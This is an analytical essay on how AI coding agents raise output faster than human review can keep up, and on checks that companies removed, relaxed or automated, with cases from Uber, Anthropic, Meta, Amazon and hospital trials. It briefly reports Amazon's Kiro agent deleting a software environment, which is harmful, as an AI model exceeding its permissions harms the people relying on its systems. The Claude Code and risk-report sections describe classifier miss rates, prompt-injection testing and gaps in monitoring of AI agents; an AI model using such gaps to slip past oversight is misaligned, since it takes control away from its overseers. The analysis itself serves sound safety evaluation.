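Xu and colleagues estimate that each core contributor made 164 fewer commits a year, a fall that ten reviews can hardly explain. Some of the fall may come from how the team classified developers. Those who qualify as core because they had an unusually busy year will tend to be less busy the next year, with or without Copilot. Comparing them with equally active developers in the other languages would remove this effect, but it is unclear from the team's equations whether they did so. The rise in reviewing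 is harder to explain this way, since busy reviewers should also have become less busy. However, that rise is only marginally significant in the main analysis.

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, found that project maintainers with free access to GitHub Copilot reviewed fewer pull requests. GitHub gave this access to maintainers of its highest-ranked projects, and the team compared those just inside the cut-off with those just outside it over two years from July 2022. For those with free access, coding's share of recorded activity was 5.4 percentage points higher, and the share for project management, which includes reviewing pull requests, was 10 points lower.

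The size of this shift is doubtful. Free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot from about 10 to 16 percent. If the other 84 percent did not change how they worked, the users would have had to cut project management's share of their activity by about 60 percentage points, but it made up only about 40 percent of activity to begin with. Something besides maintainers' own use of Copilot probably contributed.

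Both teams could still be right about the direction. Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers who had the tool with similar maintainers who did not, and both groups probably received much the same work from other people. In the projects that Xu and colleagues studied, the people submitting code could also have the tool. A maintainer's assistant may take over some reviewing, while other people may use theirs to submit more code for that maintainer to review. An evaluator who gives AI only to the reviewers in a test would miss this additional work.

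Maintainers with free access also uploaded more code directly and submitted slightly fewer pull requests. Someone has to accept a pull request, but a developer with the right permissions can upload code without approval. Some of the directly uploaded code probably went into small or new projects that have no other reviewer. Still, the shift suggests that some of the additional code skipped review by a second person.

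There are also signs of the other responses to overload. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) found that projects received more code with Copilot but needed more time to coordinate its integration, according to Xu and colleagues' summary. Some projects have turned work away. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a program for transferring data, stopped paying people to report security flaws. Xu and colleagues say that large numbers of AI-generated reports had taken up reviewers' attention but contained nothing they could act on.

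### Code that takes longer to check

The early Copilot completed a few lines at a time, so a developer could check each suggestion as it appeared, but an agent can edit dozens of files before anyone reviews the changes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the 806 adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025.

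In the first month, projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain had disappeared after two months. The number of warnings from a program that scans code for possible problems remained higher, by 30 percent on average, and so did a measure of how hard the code is to follow, by 42 percent.

He and colleagues treat scanner warnings as an estimate of the effort needed to review possible problems, because scanners also raise false alarms. Adopting Cursor therefore left projects with more to check even after the burst of output ended. Much of the increase in warnings came from the projects getting bigger. But the code was still about 9 percent more complex than in comparable projects after the team adjusted for project size and development speed.

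Complexity lengthens the review queue because each change takes longer to review. If the travel company's half-hour reviews became 40-minute reviews, the same 20 hours would cover 30 changes a week instead of 40. Complexity also slows down whoever works on the code next. In the statistical model by He and colleagues, doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added later by about 65 percent. They doubt that this alone ended the speed-up, since complexity would have had to roughly triple. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

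These results may not carry over to companies. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like. A company with mandatory review and testing may fix problems before they accumulate. The agents of 2024 and early 2025 were also much weaker than today's, and a better agent might write simpler code.

### What office workers changed first

Evidence from outside programming suggests that people change their own tasks before they change how they work together. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomised experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot (not GitHub Copilot), which drafts and summarises emails and documents, and also summarises meetings.

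Workers who used the AI tool in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31 percent drop. Among everyone given access, including people who seldom used it, the drop was 1.3 hours. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Dillon and colleagues explain that people can change how they handle email on their own, but changing a meeting requires coordinating with others.

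Review usually requires coordination too. Someone can start drafting reports with AI on their own, but assigning more people to check reports takes a manager's decision, so output may grow before anyone reorganises the checking. In this experiment, however, regular users seemed to finish documents faster but did not write significantly more of them, so their colleagues probably had little more to review. The time saved on email could have gone into more careful checking, but the researchers could not tell, because they recorded activity in Microsoft's software without seeing the content of anyone's work.

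Copilot use also varied widely between firms. Workers with access used it in 6 percent of weeks on average at one firm and in 75 percent at another. A worker's firm predicted use much better than the worker's earlier habits did. A developer who measures the reviewing load at one customer therefore can't assume it will be the same at another.

Research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark also suggests that individual habits are changing faster than jobs. As Dillon and colleagues report, 41 percent of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on hours or earnings. If people work the same hours, any new checking has to replace something else they did.

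### Review as the bottleneck at an AI company

The clearest example of output outgrowing review comes from Anthropic, which builds AI agents. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

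Anthropic explains this with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If writing takes a share *p* of the time spent on a change, and an agent makes writing *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Suppose engineers spend 80 percent of their time writing code and 20 percent reviewing it. If writing becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only about 3.3 times faster, and review takes up two-thirds of the time.

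But Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. If they worked the same hours as in 2024, they spent 12.5 percent as much time on each line, including both writing and reviewing. In the example, reviewing alone used to take 20 percent of the original time, so even engineers who did nothing but review would have had less than two-thirds of their former review time for each line. The 20 percent is invented, but review time per line must have fallen if reviewing took more than 12.5 percent of the total in 2024.

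A drop in reading time per line may matter less than it seems. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates productivity gains, and if AI-written code is wordier, each line may need less attention. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. But wordier code would also mean that much of the extra reading brings little benefit. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the code-analysis company GitClear suggesting that AI users produce about four times as much code while delivering roughly a tenth more value. GitClear's Bill Harding attributes part of even that gain to stronger developers being more likely to use AI.

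Anthropic gives no catch rate for its human reviewers. As evidence that Claude's code works, it reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. It also has a Claude model judge whether each coding session succeeded, and a session that needed corrections doesn't count as a success. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Better code would produce these trends, but so would weaker review, as with the travel company's count of caught faults.

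### Work that nobody did before

Some of the additional work is new. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. The amount of review this work needs varies widely. A chart that a researcher makes for their own use may need none. In April 2026, by contrast, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the fixes, who thought they would have taken a person four years, had all of them to check.

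One staff member estimated that reviewing and revising code had become more than 70 percent of their job. Others used Claude to write code outside their field, including a back-end engineer who built a complex user interface. The person who requested such code may be unable to judge it, so any proper review has to come from a specialist. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

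Engineers limited how much they had to review by tending to give Claude tasks that were easy to check. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, but they expected to delegate more as the models improved. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of about 10 to 21. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

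A more recent study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests that the number of people who can produce code is growing. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. People usually decided what to do, and Claude decided how. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. An accountant who can now produce working code adds to the number of changes that need review, but not necessarily to the number of reviewers. The study counted a session as a success if the person got what they set out to get, with evidence such as passing tests or committed work, so the voucher change would have qualified.

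### Time, output and quality

These studies say much more about how people spend their time than about whether errors get through.

| | Tool and period | Time or output measured | Quality measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot preview, 2021–22 | Code, pull requests, reviews | Revisions after submission |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–24 | Shares of activity | None |
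| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2023–24 | Hours, meetings, documents | None |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–25 | Commits, lines of code | Warnings, complexity, duplication |
| Anthropic, staff study | Claude, 2025 | Self-reported use and output, usage records | Staff opinions only |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | Claude, to mid-2026 | Lines merged | Corrections, success as judged by Claude |

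None of these studies measured what share of faults the human reviewers caught or how long a review took. Dillon and colleagues have the strongest design because they assigned the tool at random, but their tool is the least like an agent. The 2026 figures on agents come from a company describing its own product and, in one case, its own staff. An outside researcher could learn a good deal just by recording how long reviewers spend on each change before and after a team adopts an agent.

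### Where future reviewers come from

A company that is short of reviewing hours can assign more people to review if it has people who can do it. Suppose it has 20 engineers who can review, two of them leave each year, and a beginner needs five years to reach their level. If the company stops hiring beginners today, it will see no drop in reviewers for five years, because people already in training will replace those who leave. It will then lose two reviewers a year, leaving it with 10 ten years from today. If it starts hiring beginners again when the number first drops, it will wait another five years for the first of them to qualify.

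The supply of future reviewers depends on how many beginners there are and on whether they learn to judge code. One senior engineer at Anthropic said that junior colleagues now came with questions less often, though they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Another said they could supervise Claude because they had learned to program "the hard way" and knew what a good answer should look like. They thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Relying on Claude may erode the skills needed to supervise it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Employment among young programmers could therefore stay high while few of them learned to review code.

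AI may be bringing more beginners into open-source software. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 GitHub finding that more than a third of contributors to the ten most popular projects made their first contribution after signing up for Copilot. Some of these newcomers may stay, learn how a project works and eventually review for it, but until then they add to what existing reviewers have to read.

A company might need fewer reviewers in five years if agents make fewer mistakes or automated checks improve. If it stops training beginners now, it is relying on needing fewer reviewers by the time its experienced engineers leave.

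## Checks that are removed, relaxed or automated after deployment

A company with too few reviewers can also require less review, usually in stages. Suppose the travel company requires two engineers to approve every change to its billing code. The second approval delays each release by a day, and in 300 changes the second engineer has found no fault that the first missed. The manager limits the second approval to large changes, then to changes that their author considers risky, and after a few months nobody asks for it. The company's risk assessment still lists approval by two engineers as a check on every change.

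Removing, relaxing or automating a check is easy to defend, because people notice the delay it causes every day but would notice its benefit only when a fault got through. The manager who cuts the check probably didn't write the safety argument that depends on it, and may never have read that argument.

A long run of reviews without a catch is also weaker evidence than it looks. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. After 300 changes without a catch, the manager can conclude with that confidence that the second engineer catches a fault in at most about 1 percent of changes. But that figure is the share of changes that are faulty when they reach the second engineer, multiplied by the engineer's catch rate. If the engineer catches 80 percent of faults, at most about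 1.25 percent of the changes are faulty. If the engineer skims and catches only 20 percent, up to 5 percent could be faulty with the same record. The second approval might also prevent faults without catching any, if authors take more care when they know a colleague will read their work.

The manager may still be right to drop the second engineer's check. If the first engineer misses almost nothing, the second could use the time better elsewhere. But it is dangerous to leave the dropped check in the risk assessment, because the next manager who wants to cut something will assume it is still being done.

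### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving car project had dropped several checks by the time one of its test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The vehicle was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

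The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had programmed because of concerns about false alarms. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards a phone streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before impact.

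Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two operators in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to monitor the system and record events. It then introduced a simpler display and removed the second operator. Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Supervisors could have seen from recordings made inside the vehicles that an operator was using a phone, but they rarely looked at them.

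Uber had practical reasons for removing the second operator and switching off the braking, but both decisions made it rely more on the remaining operator. The Safety Board found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the first and taken away a protection against complacency. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the phone. That check worked without being a formal duty, so it was easy to overlook when Uber decided that one person could do the job.

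The Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. A second operator might not have prevented the crash. In the flight experiment by Skitka's team, adding a second crew member made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong instructions, although a colleague watching television is much easier to notice than one who has misjudged an instruction. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, left the Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and started monitoring operators in real time.

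### Automated approval in Claude Code

In Tempe, Uber relied on a person to make up for missing automation. Anthropic, by contrast, has replaced a human check in its coding agent, Claude Code, with an automated one, and has evidence that the automated check is better.

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran commands they had not approved in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on most individual and team plans have instead started in *auto mode* since 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.

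Many users had already relaxed the old check themselves. They approved 97 percent of the agent's requests, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Auto mode should therefore be compared with what users were actually doing, which was much less than reading every command.

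Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 percent).

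Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue and is much stronger evidence for it than a high overall approval rate. It could also happen if the testers who reached 50 requests had been clicking fastest all along.

The developer ran this study on its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than someone working on their employer's database. But only a very large difference in care would close a gap of 75 percentage points.

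A more serious omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the study. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic does say that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include at least one block, which suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode and because it covers only flagged sessions. Anthropic does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, and a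 higher share in auto mode could cancel out the difference. For example, if each mode had 10,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto ones, the reported percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions with manual approval and 7 in auto mode.

A third test concerned *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resist such attacks, but it shows little about how much protection the classifier adds. It also didn't compare the classifier with human approvers.

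The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. In the meantime, he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that safety depends less on checks.

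Removing the requests also leaves more for the final review to catch, because the user sees the finished change but not the steps that led to it. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to figures that Hyrax, a software vendor, attributes to Anthropic. There are also more changes to review, as users on business plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, although the keenest users may simply have adopted it first.

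Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on). Although people caught just 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, judging a few important actions is a different job from clicking through dozens of routine ones. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests to act. They may often reject a plan just because they want something else, but that still means they are reading it.

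The design keeps a human fallback that deserves more testing. The software returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress. People are then in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators, because they take over after a long stretch of approving nothing, when the agent has repeatedly tried actions that looked dangerous.

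### Who approves finished code at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a team of AI agents to take over some code review, after customers said their developers were only skimming many changes.

According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the team that builds Claude Code no longer required a second person to read every change by October. Claude runs the tests and another agent reviews the result. After an engineer submits the change, more agents search it for faults and vote on one another's findings, and a separate security review can also stop it. A classifier then decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author.

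Between June and September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. If the volume had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, the number of changes it had to undo would have risen by a fifth. As with the travel company's new agent, whether this is an improvement depends on how one counts faults (per change or in total).

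Wang treats these reversals, along with incidents, as signs that the team has cut human review too far. They are better evidence than a count of faults caught in review because they include faults that reviewers missed, though only those that someone later noticed. The voucher error would not have appeared in these figures for a month, and it would never have counted as a reversal if the engineers had then fixed it with a new change.

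All of the AI reviewers are Claude models, and Claude also writes about 90 percent of the code. The developer paddo (2026) objects to this in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. In paddo's own records, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of the 51 changes it reviewed after Claude had passed them.

These are one developer's records, and a fresh review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. But they count against a claim by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, who argues in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that agents with narrow, separate assignments don't share blind spots. Separate assignments probably reduce the overlap, but agents built on one model can still make the same mistakes, as Ghanem warns.

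Code review is meant to find faults and also, according to Wang, to spread knowledge of the code through the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by the Claude Code team's account, nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. If people stop learning the code by reviewing it, the approvals that still require a person may become less reliable.

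### What changed between Anthropic's two risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. In August, Anthropic still listed pull request reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that these reviews are based on Claude Opus 4.8 and infers that people no longer do most internal code review.

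Anthropic's staff describe a similar change. Clinton writes that the company reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and that some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Mandatory human review therefore no longer seems to be the general rule that the February report described. The Claude Code team's practice is weaker evidence for this, because its code is in a separate repository that the February statement may not have covered.

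| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code reviewer | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agent transcripts a researcher reads each week | About 20 | About 50 |
| Stated risk from sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |

Automated monitoring of the company's own agents also expanded, but people see only what its filters pass on. In two of Anthropic's tests, the filter that removes false alarms also discarded most of the real problems, according to thezvi. Outside reviewers could not check how well the human part of this monitoring works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the report itself for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight.

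Automated checks can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's February 2026 report still listed such classifiers as a safeguard. Anthropic has since raised that report's risk rating from very low to low, as thezvi notes.

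### Meta and Amazon

In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of its products' privacy and social risks. Human assessors previously had to approve product changes. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision, with requirements to meet before launch.

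Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The automated decisions depend heavily on what the product team writes in the questionnaire, so they may miss something that the team never considered but a human assessor could have asked about. Audits would find such cases only if the auditors looked beyond the questionnaire.

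Amazon, by contrast, reportedly added a human check after deployment. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro deleted a software environment, causing a 13-hour outage of a tool that cloud customers use to track their costs. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, not AI. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that, after further outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how far AI was responsible for the outages.

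A senior engineer is more likely to recognise a dangerous change, but requiring their signature doesn't give them more time to read it. The rule would also send more work to experienced people, who were already reviewing more in the study by Xu and colleagues. The case shows that a company can restore a human check, but the reports don't include the share of faults these engineers catch, so it is unclear whether restoring the check worked.

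### Deciding whether a replacement is good enough

Before replacing a check, a company needs to know which errors the old check caught, whether the new one catches them, and whether the two fail on the same cases. It can learn much of this by running both checks on the same items. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers provides enough figures to make this comparison for auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
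|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode caught 800 commands that testers missed and missed 6 that testers caught. Adding testers to auto mode would raise the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, so the human check adds little here. In total, 110 commands got past both, slightly more than the roughly 100 expected if their misses were independent. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked and only 5 percent of those it allowed.

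Counting errors is not enough to judge the exchange if some errors are much worse than others. Failing to catch 6 more commands would be a bad exchange if those 6 could destroy a company's records and the other 800 could only delete temporary files. The 110 commands that passed both checks need some other protection, such as backups or limits on what the agent can access.

A company also has to look for benefits of the old check that nobody listed. The second Uber operator could notice a colleague using a phone, and code reviewers learn how a system works. Comparing catch rates would miss both benefits. Past incidents are a useful source of cases, but a one-sided one, because they include only faults that earlier checks missed. Clinton estimates that Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. That estimate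 doesn't cover faults that human reviewers used to catch and the new system would miss.

Updating an automated check replaces it with a different one, which can miss things the old one caught. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode after tests by the research organisation Apollo Research, the new version caught about half of the simulated attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. The change was worthwhile, and Anthropic knew about the new misses because Apollo ran the new version on attacks the company had never seen.

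Whoever approves the replacement should revise the safety argument at the same time, adding the new check's catch rate and the conditions for restoring the old one. At the travel company, the manager would have to delete the sentence about two engineers approving every billing change, then decide whether the rest of the risk assessment still holds.

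## Testing the changed workflow before and during introduction

A company that compares an old check with its replacement on the same items learns which errors each one catches today, but not how people will work after the change. To learn that, someone has to test the whole workflow with the people in it, before or while the company introduces the system. Hospitals have the most experience with such tests, and an example from before today's AI shows why testing the software alone is not enough.

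### Computerised ordering in two children's hospitals

Computerised order entry lets doctors order medicines and tests on a computer instead of on paper. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced a commercial system across all its wards in six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports that mortality among children transferred there for specialist care rose from 2.80 percent (39 of 1,394) in the 13 months before the change to 6.57 percent (36 of 548) in the five months after it. The researchers had expected mortality to fall. When they adjusted for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the change (95 percent confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

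The most likely explanations involve the work around the software. In *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, Carr and First (2014) report that doctors spent more time entering orders and less time caring for patients. Children also received medicines later, because the hospital now kept the medicines in its pharmacy instead of at the bedside. The software could have caused these delays even if it processed every order correctly, so testing only the software would not have revealed them.

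A children's hospital in Seattle introduced the same kind of software without a rise in deaths. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared mortality in the hospital's intensive care unit during the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. Mortality fell from 4.22 to 3.46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The team credits careful design, implementation and support.

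Only 284 of the children in the Seattle study were transferred, the group in which deaths rose in Pittsburgh. The published percentages imply 12 deaths among 125 of these children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. A rough confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.3 to 1.5. A tripling like Pittsburgh's is therefore unlikely in Seattle, but a smaller rise is possible.

Neither study can prove that the workflow made the difference, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the new system from everything else that changed. The Pittsburgh study also compared 13 months before the change with only five months after it, which covered fewer seasons, and children's illnesses vary with the season. Rosenbloom, Harrell and colleagues (2006) raised a related objection in the title of their reply, which refers to a perceived increase in mortality after "process and policy changes"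 introduced with the software. The distinction between the software and those changes matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, because that hospital might keep its medicines at the bedside. But the children in Pittsburgh were treated under the software and the new procedures together.

Pittsburgh seems to have been an exception. Stanford Children's Health's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* reports fewer deaths after a third children's hospital introduced computerised ordering. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a review that excluded studies on children, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computerised ordering as with paper. But 13 of its 16 studies were also before-and-after comparisons. Even if the average benefit is real, a hospital can't use it to predict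 what will happen if it also changes where it keeps medicines and how long doctors spend at a keyboard.

### A mammography trial with fewer readings

The Pittsburgh hospital changed every ward within a week, so it had no comparison group of similar patients still receiving care under the old workflow. A randomised trial creates such a group. The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial is a good model for testing human checks because it tested a redesigned workflow in ordinary practice.

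European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial changed this for about half of 105,934 women. An AI system gave each of their examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 10, and two read the rest, about 7 percent. The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more.

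The trial team designed the new workflow with the radiologists' attention in mind. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start so that they would be more suspicious where cancer was more common and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare, which is the threshold adjustment that signal detection theory recommends. But the software hid the marks until the radiologists turned them on at the end of their own reading, much like designs that make people commit to a judgement before seeing advice.

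The radiologists did not simply follow the system. Their instructions were to call back every woman in the highest-risk group, roughly the top 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 percent of them.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
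| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44 percent, while screening found 29 percent more cancers. The trial counted readings, not the time they took, so the time saved could be larger or smaller than 44 percent.

The trial's main outcome was the *interval cancer* rate, which counts cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The number of cancers found was not enough to show that fewer dangerous ones were missed, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The team had decided in advance to accept the new workflow if the trial could rule out an increase in the interval cancer rate of more than 20 percent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers,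 Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12 percent lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The new workflow therefore met the criterion, but it may not have reduced interval cancers at all. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12 percent as an established reduction, which the data don't support.

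The last row of the table is close to a catch rate for the whole workflow, but it somewhat overstates the AI group's performance. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared in that time, the drop should have been about 76, so most of them would probably have appeared later or never. Finding a cancer years early can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms leads to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

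MASAI still provides much better evidence than a test of the AI system alone, because it counted the errors that radiologists missed as well as those they caught. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in this way. Those regions should not assume the same results with different software or less experienced radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in the trial had more than five years' experience.

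### When the same reviewers work in both groups

Before each session, the MASAI radiologists rolled a die to decide whether they would read examinations with or without AI. This made the comparison fair, because a particularly good radiologist contributed to both groups. For the same reason, any lasting change in the radiologists would have affected both groups.

Suppose the travel company gives its engineers an AI reviewing aid for a randomly chosen half of code changes. Before the aid was introduced, they caught 80 percent of faults. Six months later, they catch 78 percent with the aid and 70 percent without it. The trial shows a gain of 8 points from the aid, although the engineers catch fewer faults with it than they did before it was introduced. Colonoscopy trials whose control groups had already used AI have the same problem. If the company instead gives the aid to half of its engineers,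 those with it catch 78 percent and the others still catch 80 percent, so the trial shows a loss of 2 points.

The MASAI results contain a pattern that this design cannot explain. For the first 80,033 women, Sánchez gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these women from the final totals leaves about 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000 for the last quarter of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to read with AI and perhaps trusted it more. The fall in the group without AI could easily be due to chance, but a slight decline in the radiologists' unaided reading would look the same and make the AI appear more helpful than it was.

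Randomising reviewers solves this problem but creates others. A company with 20 engineers would have only ten in each group, and one unusually careful engineer could decide the result. The engineers also talk to each other and share a queue. If those with the aid produce more code, their colleagues without it may have more to review. The trial would then underestimate any harm, because the aid would have made the comparison group's reviews worse too.

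### AI devices at randomly chosen hospitals

Assigning whole sites to the old or new workflow avoids most of this mixing. The US Veterans Health Administration did this in its colonoscopy trial because it could not afford AI devices for every medical centre. It bought more than 100 in late 2022 and allocated them to randomly selected centres, according to MedPath. Managers might otherwise have favoured the keenest hospitals. The resulting randomised study covered 334,000 colonoscopies.

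The comparison hospitals, where Dominitz and colleagues found no overall improvement, were especially useful for interpreting weaker endoscopists' results. Among those who had found adenomas in fewer than 40 percent of patients, 55 percent reached that level after the devices arrived, compared with 20 percent at hospitals without devices, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Some people with a poor record in one period do better in the next without any help, so a before-and-after study without this comparison would have credited the devices with all of the improvement.

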